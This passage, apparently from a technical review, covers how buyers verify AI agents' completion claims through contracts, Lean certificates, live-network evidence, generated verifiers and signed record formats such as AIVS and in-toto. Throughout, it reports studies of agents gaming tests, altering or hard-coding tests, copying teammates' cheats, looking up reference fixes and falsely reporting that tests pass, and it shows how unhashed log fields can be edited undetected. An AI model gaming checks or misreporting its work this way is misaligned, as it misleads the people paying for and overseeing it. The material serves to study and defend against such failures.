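ECT's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because Liu designed the faults around the contract's own requirements. That favors a verifier that checks exactly those requirements. Liu also removed the checks one at a time, which gives a better idea of what each contributes:

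| Check removed | Fault it was meant to catch | Extra errors in 36 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Required answers present | Missing answer | 36 unsafe completions |
| Scope | Wrong entity or date | 12 unsafe completions |
| Call succeeded and validated | Hidden tool error | 0 |
| Receipt exists in the ledger | Invented receipt | 0 |
| Recalculation | Altered value | 36 unsafe completions |
| Permitted calculation | None in the experiment | Not measured |
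| Recovery still possible | Repeated call | 36 false "stuck" verdicts |

The zeros do not show that a check is useless, because checks can overlap. For instance, an invented receipt also leaves required evidence missing, which another check can catch.

In the second experiment, the agents could keep working after a refusal. Liu started each of 24 new tasks both with complete evidence and with a gap that the agent could repair. The main analysis left out two tasks that tested the trust boundary, and three repetitions of the rest gave 66 runs per method from each starting point. When the evidence was incomplete at the start, 0 of 66 runs with ECT ended with an unsupported answer, compared with 40 of 66 with the critic, which now had its full controller. Across both starting points, 97 of 132 runs with ECT ended in a supported completion, compared with 92 of 132 with the controller. The difference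 was 3.8 percentage points (95% interval 0 to 9.1), so the stricter check did not reduce the amount of finished work.

On average, an ECT run took 0.9 more decision turns, 4,653 more tokens and 2.3 more seconds than a controller run, and cost about a quarter of a cent more. In 35 of the 132 runs, the agent failed to reach a supported completion within its budget.

All the tasks were synthetic, took only six forms and used simulated tools, and the second experiment ran on one model setup. The more serious limit for the buyer is that an operator who controls the adapter can invent two receipts with zero failures, compute a matching ledger digest and obtain the verdict "complete". Liu points out that binding records by their hashes is neither a signature nor remote attestation (a hardware-backed statement about what software a machine is running). ECT protects the buyer from an agent's mistakes,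 but it stops a dishonest operator only if someone else writes the ledger.

### Claims written in Lean

ECT's fixed list of operations cannot express "the parser accepts exactly the dates that exist". Koomullil's proposed certificates can express such claims because they are written in Lean. A certificate is valid if Lean's kernel accepts its proofs and those proofs rest only on Lean's three standard axioms and assumptions the certificate declares. Without the second condition, an agent could use `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts in place of any missing proof.

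Koomullil sorts the assumptions into four tiers: Lean's own axioms, standard mathematics that the library does not yet contain in the right form, cryptographic assumptions, and judgments by a model or a person, such as whether two sentences mean the same. Better libraries can eventually turn the mathematical and cryptographic assumptions into proofs, but not the judgments, so an auditor has to ask how well the operator has tested each judgment. For the rest of the audit, the auditor recomputes the digest, runs the kernel, lists the axioms and compares the certified output with the delivered one. These steps need no access to the model, its prompts or its random seeds.

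A certificate for an agent's action contains the state before, the state after, conditions on both, and proofs that the conditions hold. The proofs in Koomullil's implementation need no axioms. This makes them very solid, but it doesn't show whether a person chose the right conditions.

An agent that can choose the theorem can also prove an easier one. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, prevent this by having the checker, which they call the Airlock, form the statement from a contract that both parties have signed. The consumer in Necula's scheme derives its own verification condition for the same purpose. In their example, a travel agency's agent earns €300 once it has booked three nights and obtained a visa. If x is the record of the task, h a hotel and m an amount, the goal is

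Goal(x) ⇔ (for each night n in {1, 2, 3} there are h and m with (h, n, m) in x.booked) and x.visa = granted.

If the agent tries to collect the money while the visa is pending, the statement is false and has no proof. Once the consulate grants the visa, the proof succeeds and the Airlock pays without asking the client.

The proof is about the record x, so the parties still have to trust the tools that fill it in. Some conditions are also hard to define formally, such as whether a hotel is good enough. For those, the parties agree in advance on a model and a prompt, and treat the model's rating as the truth.

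### Claims about a live system

A true statement about a running network can become false a minute later. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) addresses this problem with EvidenceNet, a system in which several agents each control one router and none can see the whole network.

The contract consists of observation atoms. Each atom names a router, an exact query, a rule for reading the answer, a condition for success and a rule for freshness. To show that two routers have connected to each other, the contract needs two atoms, because each router must report the other. A trusted program called the broker collects the answers after the change. It labels each one with its source and its epoch, a counter that rises with every successful configuration command. The completion decision A is positive only if

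A = C ∧ X ∧ V ∧ (B ∧ F ∧ Q ∧ S for every atom).

C means that every atom has a record, and X means that the declared relations between records hold. B means that a record came from the right router and command and still matches its hash. F means that the record is current, and Q means that it meets the success condition. S is a language model's verdict on each atom, and V is its verdict on the whole. The model can block completion but can't overrule a failed check.

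Zhang and his co-authors replayed 45 sets of agents' commands on small test networks. In 32 cases the network ended in the intended state, and EvidenceNet accepted exactly those 32. A baseline given only the record of the commands accepted none, since an accepted command does not show how the rest of the network responded.

The researchers then prepared 27 cases in which the observations looked right but came from the wrong router, belonged to a substituted record or were out of date. A judge that looked only at the content accepted all 27, while EvidenceNet's fixed rules rejected all 27.

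The language model contributed nothing to that result. In a separate test, two models each accepted all 24 evidence files that had visible defects. The defects were of four kinds, including an old snapshot and the output of an undeclared command. A simple rule-based program caught all 24, but the researchers had written it to detect those four kinds.

A later auditor can recheck a Lean certificate but cannot repeat an observation of a network that has since changed. For that observation, the auditor has to rely on the broker and the routers, which Zhang and colleagues assume are honest.

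Checks on live systems also need a deadline. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026), agents copied and deleted files in a service that spreads data over several sites, where changes take time to arrive. A verifier read the state every three seconds for up to 30 seconds and returned "fulfilled", "violated" or "not determined". Of 56 deletions, 16 failed this test, and a single reading when the agent reported would have accepted 9 of those. When the researchers enforced the verdict and allowed further attempts, 109 of 112 copying tasks ended in an accepted completion, and later readings contradicted none of them.

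### When the contract leaves something out

Those 109 copies all had the right number of bytes, but the contract did not cover their contents, so a corrupted file of the right length would have passed. Likewise, no method in this section checks a requirement that nobody wrote down.

In Koomullil's experiment with file-handling agents, for example, the Lean-checked program missed six unsafe actions even though it applied its conditions correctly each time. Five of the actions were deletions that stayed within the contract's limit of five. The sixth moved a recently modified file, and the contract had no condition on a file's age for moves.

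Software can find some omissions. *SpecAgent* (2026) describes agents that write formal specifications, and a completeness probe that tests them. The probe calls a function twice with the same input and tries to prove, from the specification alone, that the two results are equal. Suppose the parser's specification covers 29 February only in leap years. It would then allow the parser to either accept or reject 29 February 2023, so the proof would fail and the buyer would learn that a case is missing. But if the specification wrongly accepts 29 February in every year, it always determines the answer, and the probe doesn't detect the error.

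A contract can also be too strict. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had a separate AI verifier write tests for correct programs. Fewer than 1% of its tests were wrong, yet these and a few other overly strict tests would have blocked 8 of 15 correct programs. Most of the wrong tests required behavior the specification had left open, such as accepting passwords with characters that cannot be encoded.

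### When the agent writes the contract

An agent that controls its own contract can change it to fit the work. If a test keeps failing, the agent can remove it from the list, and every digest and proof will still pass verification. An honest agent can also write a faulty contract. If it treats 29 February as valid every year, it will put the same mistake into the parser and the contract, so the parser will satisfy the contract despite being wrong.

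Agents also leave requirements out of the specifications they write. *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (Tufano, McClure and colleagues, 2026) examined this using 90 bugs that developers had fixed at Google. An agent saw only the fixed code, wrote a specification for it, and then wrote tests from that specification. In 61.1% of attempts, the specification included the rule that the original bug had broken. When it did, the tests caught the bug 54.9% of the time, compared with 19.4% when it did not. Bugs that are easy to describe may also be easy to catch, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference. Common omissions included whole functions, error handling, exact constants and boundary conditions. A date parser could easily fail on any of the last three.

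Having a separate author write the tests helps somewhat. Sion and April planted 46 faults in three small services. A verifier that had not seen the builder's conversation detected 11 of the faults more often than the builder's own tests did, and one less often. They did equally well on the other 34. In several cases the builder had implemented a subtle rule correctly but never tested it, so a later change could have broken it unnoticed.

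Sion and April propose letting an agent draft the contract but requiring a person to approve it before anyone writes the program. Unclear points stay in the contract as open questions, which for the parser could include whether to accept two-digit years. Their experiment did not include such contracts, but it suggests that this early stage is a good time to raise those questions. A verifier working from the specification alone raised one deliberately unclear point in four of five runs, while the builder never raised it.

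Some requirements have no available evidence. *Veritas* (2026), a system in which agents generate verifiers, instructs the agents to skip such requirements rather than invent a substitute. This avoids false precision, but the buyer still needs to know what the verifier skipped. Sion and April's sample report therefore has a separate "not verified" heading.

The agent can safely read the contract as long as it cannot edit it. When Orzechowski and colleagues told agents the exact target, condition and deadline, the number of failed copying tasks fell from 23 to 8 out of 56. The agents still reported six of those eight as complete, so the independent check was still necessary. However, an agent that sees the exact tests could write a parser that handles the four listed dates but gets other leap days wrong.

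## Whether the check measures what was claimed

If a parser handles the four dates in the contract but gets other leap days wrong, the test service will still sign a true report that the right commit passed. Signatures and digests protect the result of a check, but they cannot make the check detect more errors.

### How a genuine pass can mislead

Real test suites have similar gaps. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a bug in how the Python charting library seaborn fitted curves to data with missing values. The project's test covered only the case where both inputs had missing values, so an AI agent's incorrect patch passed the benchmark.

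*SWE-ABS* (2026) adds tests for changed code that no original test runs, and for code that passes the original tests with results that look right but are wrong. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). The patches came from the top 30 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. All 30 changed rank, according to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026).

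In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) also examined these 500 issues. Patches by Claude Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of them. An AI auditor then searched for inputs on which each passing patch behaved differently from the developers' own fix. Nearly a third of the passing patches failed this audit, which lowered the success rate to 58.2%. Some of the differences may concern behavior that the issue left open, so some rejected patches may be correct.

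Stricter tests can also reject good work. SWE-ABS found that 53 of the 500 tasks had gained tests tied to one specific solution, and revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation. Such a test would lead the buyer to refuse to pay an honest operator.

An agent's own test run may be accurate and still prove little. In Cuadron and Gupta's *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), the coding agent Codex CLI reported "All 17 tests pass" for a step that passed only one of three hidden tests.

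For tasks without a test suite, the evidence may be a tool's reply or the agent's prose. A tool can return a success message when nothing has changed, and a grader can accept a confident but unsupported answer. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, describe an agent that fetched a web page and received only its opening line. The agent wrote "The article states it directly", added a gallery number that was not in the text it had received, and got full credit.

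### When the agent aims at the test

An agent may also pass a check in ways its instructions forbid, such as altering the tests, writing code that recognizes the test inputs, or finding the reference answer. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against combining these behaviors into one rate, because they work differently.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made manipulation easy to count by changing tests to contradict the written task, for example by requiring a parser to accept 29 February 2023. A correct solution fails these tests, so any pass shows manipulation. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured exploits in tasks that involve tool use. Luo and colleagues audited 3,810 passing runs on ordinary benchmarks. In most of the violations on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of larger software issues, the agent looked up the finished fix in the project's version history.

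| Study | What the rate covers | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, October 2025 | Software issues, one expected result altered | GPT-5 | 76% |
| Zhong and colleagues, October 2025 | Software issues, contradictory tests | GPT-5 | 54% |
| Zhong and colleagues, October 2025 | Short programming problems, one expected result altered | GPT-5 | 2.9% |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, May 2026 | Tasks with tool use | Lowest and highest of several | 0% and 13.9% |
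| Luo and colleagues, September 2026 | SWE-Bench Pro tasks that the models passed | Claude Opus 4.7, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 | 24%, 73%, 11% |
| Luo and colleagues, September 2026 | SWE-Bench Pro tasks that the models passed | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | 2%, 68%, 0% |

Luo and colleagues do not attribute the large drop in the newest models to better alignment. The models did not all have the same access to the version history and the internet, which may have contributed. Differences in which tasks each model passed explain only a little of the drop for Anthropic's models. On the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, the rate still fell from 66.7% to 11.1%.

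Letting agents stop and flag a faulty task for a person also helps reduce gaming. When Zhong and colleagues added this option, GPT-5's rate of gaming the contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. A completion contract could include the same option.

### Hard and soft evidence

Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, separate evidence that anyone can check from evidence that rests on the agent's word. They treat the log as a hash chain of events. Let V be a set of deterministic programs, the verifiers. Each takes an event e and a property φ, and may consult an outside reference but not the agent's internal state. Then

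e is *hard* evidence for φ if some v in V returns v(e, φ) = accept or reject.

Evidence is *soft* if its value depends on whether text that the model wrote is true. The model's reasoning is soft, and so is the sentence "I tested all the leap years". Other evidence is hard, such as a rerun of the test suite, a commit's digest, a comparison of a database before and after the work, or a lookup of a cited court case.

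Whether the check measures what was claimed depends on which programs are in V. The definition, taken literally, would admit a program that accepts every commit. Evidence is also hard only for a particular property. Rerunning the contract's tests gives hard evidence that those tests pass, which is a weaker claim than that the parser accepts every real date and nothing else. Someone still has to choose properties that match the task. Three recent systems use AI models to help choose these properties and restrict what the models can decide.

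### Turning a finished run into claims and checks

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, start from a finished run. The input is

X = (q, R, y, W, W₀),

which stands for the task, the record of tool calls, the agent's final answer, the delivered files and, if available, a snapshot from before the work. The output is a certificate

Γ = (G, O, E, v\*),

which holds a graph of claims, the checks they require, the evidence from those checks and a verdict. For the date parser, the process would run like this:

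1. One model call extracts claims from the record and the answer, such as "the parser rejects 29 February 2023".
2. Another lists what the task requires. It sees only the task and basic data from before the work, so the agent cannot shrink the goal to "the provided tests pass".
3. A critic looks for a result that would pass the listed checks but fail the task, or the reverse. A parser that accepts 29 February every year might reveal a missing check.
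4. Separate calls propose a way to run each check, run it, and review whether the result settles the question.
5. An ordinary program combines the results into one of five verdicts: verified, supported, partial, unverified or refuted. A crashed check never counts as a pass, and records alone can't earn "verified".

The test used 445 recorded runs from Terminal-Bench 2.1, five for each of 89 command-line tasks. For each task, the verifier had to pick a run that the benchmark had passed. It succeeded on 80 tasks, compared with 74 for a method that used the same model to score the logs. Only 36 tasks had both passing and failing runs, and of those the verifier succeeded on 30 and the log-scoring method on 24. The log-scoring method's best published result, with a different model, was about 28, so the verifier's lead over that is small. A task also counted as a success if a passing run was among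 the top-ranked ones, so ties could raise the score.

The six misses show how such a verifier can go wrong. In two tasks, it verified a failing run because it based its checks on files the agent had left behind. In two others, it interpreted a clause too literally and refuted the only good run. In the last two, it could not run the decisive checks.

In one case, the verifier refuted a solution that the benchmark had given full marks. The task was to find the largest eigenvalue λ of a small matrix A and a matching eigenvector v, faster than a standard library does, with Av equal to λv within rounding. For a 2×2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the agent's code used v = (b, λ − a) whenever b was not zero. That is correct in exact arithmetic. After testing 4,083 matrices, the verifier found this one (rounded here):

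a = b = −5.4 × 10²³, c = −0.53, d = 0.93.

The true λ differs from a by about 0.5, but neighboring floating-point numbers near a are about 67 million apart, so the computer stores λ and a as the same number. The code then computes λ − a as 0 and returns v = (−1, 0) after scaling. The second entry of Av is 0.53 and that of λv is 0, so the required equation Av = λv fails. The standard library handles the same matrix correctly.

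The benchmark missed this because its two correctness tests reset the random seed to the same value, so both tried the same single matrix for each size. Its speed test used 100 more matrices per size but never checked the answers. The agent's own stress test had failed on a 2×2 matrix, but the agent kept the code anyway. Few users will need such an extreme matrix, but the task did not exclude it. Because the certificate includes the matrix and both sides of the failed equation, anyone can repeat the calculation without trusting the models that found the failure.

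### Comparing the log with the final state

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) addresses tasks such as "audit my subscriptions", for which nobody has written tests. Its system, Sauron, takes the user's request, the agent's reply, the final state of the apps and files, the log, and a list of criteria. It returns "met" or "unmet" for each criterion, with the evidence for that verdict.

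A model call searches the log and the state, and proposes claims with exact pointers to their sources. A program retrieves each source, compares exact values itself, and sends anything that needs interpretation to a separate model call that sees only the claim and the cited passage. In the researchers' example, an agent replied that it had updated a spending report. The saved report listed Amazon purchases as $1,147, but the account data the agent had retrieved showed $1,832.48. A checker could find the error only by comparing the report with the log.

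The researchers compared Sauron's verdicts with human labels on 2,586 criteria from 100 personal-assistant tasks. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls if a verifier misses unmet criteria or raises false alarms. Sauron scored 0.96. The best alternative, which inspected the final state but not the log, scored 0.92, and a judge that read only the agent's reply scored 0.65.

A second test used 637 pairs of runs, each with a clean version and one with an inserted fault. Sauron flagged 97% of the faulty runs and 2% of the clean ones. The judge that read only the reply did worse than chance, flagging 51% of the faulty runs and 68% of the clean ones. Giving it the full log raised detection to 84% and cut false alarms to 13%. But in pairs where the fault was a silently failed write, it still flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones, while Sauron separated them perfectly.

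Most of Sauron's advantage seems to come from checking both the log and the delivered files. Its F1 fell by 0.15 without the log, but by only 0.03 without the separate check on claims. Relying on the log is also a weakness for the buyer, since an operator can forge a log that agrees with the delivered files.

### Writing the check before the work

*Veritas* produces its check before any attempt exists, which is when the buyer writes the contract. A coding agent receives the task, the starting environment and a description of the evidence that will be available later. It does not see a reference solution. It writes a program that returns pass, fail or no verdict.

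The agent that writes checks in *Veritas* follows nine writing rules, and for some tasks it can consult a library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance and law. If comparing the state before and after a run can settle a requirement, that comparison overrides anything the agent under test wrote. In one customer-service task, a check written by an ordinary coding agent accepted a run because the conversation contained a date of birth, but the *Veritas* check rejected it because the database had no record of identity verification.

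The researchers compared the generated programs with the benchmarks' official verdicts, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0, and a missing verdict counted as an error. *Veritas* scored 0.79 on customer-service tasks, 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.55 on scientific tasks and 0.47 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The best of seven ordinary coding agents on each benchmark, running the same model, scored 0.73, 0.69, 0.47 and 0.39. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, however, OpenAI's own coding agent did better than *Veritas* on all three benchmarks where the researchers could compare them.

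The generated programs were mostly too strict. On Terminal-Bench they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. One of the nine writing rules is to keep each check as loose as the task allows. Without the nine rules, the agent added checks that correct work failed, which lowered the customer-service score from 0.79 to 0.25. A buyer who put such a program straight into a contract could reject a lot of correct work. Testing it first on a known good solution would help, but a buyer with a new task may not have one.

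### How one accepted cheat spreads

A weak check can also affect later work, because agents that share a repository or a team record see what the check accepted. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on problems from *ImpossibleBench*. Each problem had one wrong test, and the instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests. An agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, where an automatic check had usually marked each entry "accepted" or "rejected".

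When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose record started empty, 33% cheated in the first round. Much of that increase seems to come from a single line telling team members that any code that passed the visible tests would be labeled "accepted". Once a teammate's accepted cheat was in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Marking the cheat as rejected reduced copying but did not stop it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat also cheated. Whatever the label, the record still showed agents code that passed the faulty test.

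The cheating also carried over to new problems. Seventy percent of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. The difference nearly vanished when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw six neighbors' code without labels. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. No agent cheated on the networks' second problem.

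Most of the agents ran on one small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the percentages may not apply to real teams. Models also differed widely, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

### What independence adds

Hiding the tests keeps agents from tailoring code to them. When Zhong and colleagues did this, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer genuine tasks. Making the tests read-only instead restored the lost performance and stopped agents from editing the tests, but agents could still tailor code to them.

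Hidden tests also show whether the parts of a program work together. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests for single features and hidden tests that combined them. For a database, the visible tests covered joining and grouping separately, and a hidden test used both in one query. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden ones was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" with the test inputs hard-coded. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but part of it may be ordinary failure to make the features work together.

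The buyer could withhold some tests until after delivery and put a digest of the files in the contract, so that any later change to them would be detectable. The tests must also run somewhere the agent cannot reach. *Veritas* cites an exploit that solved no tasks but scored 100% on three benchmarks, because the benchmarks' official verifiers ran the tests in a container that the agent could modify.

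A separate verifier helps when it works from different information. Ma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write a formal specification for each issue and verify its fix against that specification. The model resolved 84.8% of issues on average, compared with 85.0% before. When the researchers supplied a correct specification, the figure rose to 95.1%, partly because the specification showed which functions to change. Only 56% of the model's own specifications passed an audit, and those that failed usually left out part of the required behavior.

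None of these studies isolates the effect of using a different model as the verifier, so its benefit is less clear. Sun and colleagues' verifier ran on the same model as the agent it checked. When the verifier sent objections back during the work, the agent solved 73 of 87 command-line tasks instead of 63, but took about ten times as long. The ability to run checks may therefore matter more than the choice of model. In Zhong and colleagues' study, models that only read the logs caught 86% to 89% of cheating on short problems, but 42% to 65% on larger software tasks.

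A person can decide what an unclear requirement means. Sauron's verdicts differed from the human labels on 65 criteria, and 62 of those differences were about how to read the criterion, not about the facts. People also disagree with each other. Two of Luo's co-authors separately judged whether the pass was earned in 39 runs. They agreed on 34, and the same person was harsher on the other five. Careful review still misses weak tests. In 2024, 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and the 500 in SWE-bench Verified came from those that passed. *Veritas* reports that a year later, 26 of the 500 still had tests that accepted wrong patches.

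## File formats that carry the record off the host

Once the buyer has chosen a check, its result usually moves from the operator's host to the buyer's machine in a bundle, a file that packs the records, and often the artifact, so that someone can check them elsewhere. The software industry already has record formats for builds and tests, and several authors proposed formats for agents in 2026. The formats differ most in what their signatures cover. In practice, the buyer needs to know whether someone could change "1 test failed" to "0 failed" without being detected.

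### What the bundle needs

For the date parser, a complete bundle could look like this:

```
contract      the completion contract, digest C
source        the delivered commit, digest D
tests         the test files, digest T
environment   digest E, and where to get the libraries
results       signed records of the test runs
log           signed records of the agent's tool calls, secrets removed
key name      which key signed the records
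```

The libraries may take up gigabytes, so the bundle can carry only their digest. That is enough to check the signed records offline, but not to rerun the tests.

Each record must have only one possible reading. A canonical form fixes the order and spacing of the data, but a record can be ambiguous before anyone converts it to that form. For example, many programs read `{"failed":1,"failed":0}` as zero failures because they keep the last value, while others keep the first. *The evidence.\* Family* (Msebenzi, 2026), a proposed format for records of agents' actions, therefore requires the verifier to refuse any record that repeats a field name. The verifier must also refuse numbers that common software cannot store exactly. Many programs turn 9007199254740993 into 9007199254740992, for instance, so the signer and the verifier could compute digests of different values.

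The bundle can name the signing key, but the buyer has to get the key itself from another source. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) calls a signature checked against an enclosed key "strictly worse than no signature at all" because it gives false assurance. Farley added a rule against trusting enclosed keys after a public test of the format exposed the gap. To check signatures offline, the buyer can save the test service's key when writing the contract, which already names that key as K.

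The verifier should come from someone other than the operator. An operator who supplies both the evidence and the program that judges it can make the program approve anything.

### AIVS, and the fields its hash leaves out

*AIVS* (Agentic Integrity Verification Standard; Stone, 2026) proposes a single compressed file that a buyer can check offline. The file contains a log with one row per action, a manifest with details of the session, a signature, a public key and a Python verifier script.

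Despite its name, AIVS is a proposal, not an adopted standard. Version 01, from September 2026, is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that publishes many of the internet's technical standards. A draft expires after six months unless its author replaces it. Farley's and Msebenzi's formats are also individual Internet-Drafts.

AIVS computes a hash for each row of the log from seven fields:

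hₖ = SHA-256(canonical JSON of row number, session, action type, tool name, cost, timestamp and hₖ₋₁).

The first row has an empty string in place of the previous hash. Earlier versions joined the fields with colons instead of using JSON, so different records could produce the same text. For example, the fields `a:b` and `c` give `a:b:c`, and so do `a` and `b:c`.

The hashes of all *n* rows are then joined and hashed once more:

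chain hash = SHA-256(h₁ ‖ h₂ ‖ … ‖ hₙ).

The operator signs this chain hash with Ed25519, a common signature method. Suppose the second row of the parser's log records a failed test run:

```
id             2                                  hashed
session_id     fix-214                            hashed
action_type    tool_call                          hashed
tool_name      shell.run                          hashed
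cost_cents     0                                  hashed
timestamp      1789000000.5                       hashed
prev_hash      h₁                                 hashed
inputs_json    {"command": "run-tests --all"}     not hashed
outputs_json   {"result": "1 test failed"}        not hashed
error          (empty)                            not hashed
```

Suppose someone changes "1 test failed" to "0 failed". None of the seven hashed fields has changed, so the buyer's verifier recomputes the same value for h₂. The later row hashes and the chain hash also stay the same, so the signature is still valid. Anyone who forwards the bundle could make this change with a text editor and no key. Changing the cost from 0 to 1 cent would break the chain, because the cost is hashed.

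Someone can change the command in the same way, for example to hide that the agent tested only one module. When an agent runs JavaScript, Stone recommends storing the full source and its digest. Both are part of the unhashed inputs, so someone can replace them together, although Stone describes storing them as "cryptographic proof of exactly what code ran".

Stone's claim that "modification of any field is detectable" is true only of the seven hashed fields. Stone later acknowledges that the hash excludes inputs, outputs and errors, so that software can shorten outputs and redact inputs without breaking the chain. This reason is weak because the draft already requires software to redact inputs before computing the row hash, so the hash could cover the redacted text. Software could also shorten outputs before hashing, or put a digest of the full output in the row and keep only the first 2,000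 characters, the limit in Stone's own software. With either method, the change from one failure to none would break the chain.

The verification procedure has other gaps:

- *Optional signature.* Without a signature, the chain protects the buyer only if the buyer received the chain hash earlier by another route.
- *Skipped checks.* Python's standard library cannot check Ed25519 signatures. If the extra package is missing, the verifier skips the signature and can still exit with the code for success.
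- *Missing comparison.* The procedure in the draft recomputes the row hashes and checks the signature on the stored chain hash, but it never checks that the two belong together. If the last row records a failed test run, an operator can delete it and both checks will still pass. One more comparison would fix this.
- *Enclosed verifier.* The script travels inside the bundle, so an operator can replace it with one that prints "VERIFIED". The buyer also has to run a stranger's code. Stone offers a separate copy for organizations that forbid bundled scripts, and every buyer would be safer using it.

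No hashed field identifies the artifact either. The commit's digest might appear in a tool's output or as an extra entry in the manifest, but the signature covers neither. An AIVS bundle therefore does not bind the test run to commit D, even if the operator is honest.

Stone warns that an agent that controls its own logging can invent a consistent log from the start, and that only the operator vouches for the timestamps and the public key.

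AIVS-Micro, a smaller format in the same draft, handles content better. It records one visit to a web page in about 200 bytes. Its signature covers the address, a digest of the page's contents, the time, a digest of the scanning program and where the scan ran. Changing the recorded page digest would invalidate the signature. If the buyer trusted the signer, the record could support a claim that a new version of a website is live.

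### in-toto: a statement about one artifact

AIVS records a session, whereas in-toto, an open-source framework for documenting how software is made, starts from the artifact. Its records are attestations, signed statements about an artifact. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, each statement lists one or more subjects by digest and has a predicate, the part that holds the facts, with a label for the predicate's type. The parser's test result could look like this, with the type labels shortened:

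```
{
  "_type": "Statement v1",
  "subject": [
    {"name": "date-parser", "digest": {"gitCommit": "D"}}
  ],
  "predicateType": "test-result v0.1",
  "predicate": {
    "result": "PASSED",
    "configuration": [
      {"name": "contract",    "digest": {"sha256": "C"}},
      {"name": "test files",  "digest": {"sha256": "T"}},
      {"name": "environment", "digest": {"sha256": "E"}}
    ],
    "passedTests": ["accepts 2024-02-29", "rejects 2023-02-29",
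                    "accepts 2000-02-29", "rejects 1900-02-29"],
    "warnedTests": [],
    "failedTests": []
  }
}
```

The signature covers the whole statement, so moving a test from the failed list to the passed list invalidates the signature. Software matches the subject by digest alone, so a pass for D can't count for D′, the commit with the renamed variable. If a statement gives several digests for one subject, a match on any of them is enough. The buyer should decide in advance which hash functions to accept, because software that relies on a weak one could accept a different file.

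The in-toto test-result format does not cover everything in the contract. It has fields for an overall result, the configuration, a web link, and lists of tests that passed, gave warnings or failed. It has no list of skipped tests, so a test that the agent switched off would not appear in any of the lists. To enforce the rule against skipped tests, the buyer's verifier has to compare the passed list with the names of all the tests in T. The format also has no field for the time of the run, which the verifier needs to check the contract's 24-hour limit.

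A maintainer's approval would be a separate statement about the same commit. In a hypothetical example from an early draft of in-toto, GitHub attests that Alice uploaded a commit and Bob approved it.

The experimental tool *beaker*, from carabiner-dev, runs a project's tests and records the results as an attestation. A more general tool from GitHub signs whatever predicate the automated workflow gives it, and the predicate in its usage example is empty. The tool's signature alone does not show that any test ran. If the agent can edit the workflow, it can write its own passing result and have it signed.

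### What exactly gets signed

The statement goes into an envelope, a wrapper that holds the data, its type and one or more signatures. The format is called DSSE, for Dead Simple Signing Envelope. Sigstore's *package dsse*, documentation from an open-source project for signing software, gives this formula for the bytes to be signed:

PAE(type, payload) = "DSSEv1" + SP + LEN(type) + SP + type + SP + LEN(payload) + SP + payload

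Here SP is a space, LEN is a length in bytes and + joins the pieces. For in-toto statements the type is always `application/vnd.in-toto+json`, according to Google Cloud. If the payload were only the short record `{"passed":225,"failed":0}`, the signer would sign this line:

`DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json 25 {"passed":225,"failed":0}`

The lengths show where each part ends, which prevents the kind of confusion that the colons caused in AIVS. The type is part of the signed data, so nobody can pass off a signed test result as another kind of document.

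The envelope also carries the payload's exact bytes. The verifier checks the signature on those bytes before reading the data inside, so the signer and verifier don't need to agree on a canonical form.

in-toto also defines a bundle that groups several attestations. However, each attestation has its own signature, so an operator can leave out the record of a failed run without affecting the others. A hash chain over all the runs would help, and so can public logs. The framework's maintainers still describe it as under development, as in-toto notes on its project page.

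### Provenance and verification summaries

If the buyer installs the parser as a compiled package, the test result for the commit does not match it, because the package has a different digest. A provenance record can link the package to the commit. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of rules for protecting software builds, and its provenance format is another in-toto predicate.

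The subject is now the package. The predicate describes the kind of build, its settings, its source code and libraries, and the platform that ran it. The buyer's verifier can trace the package's digest to commit D, then look for a passing test result for D. The record may also have enough detail for someone else to rebuild the package and compare the results.

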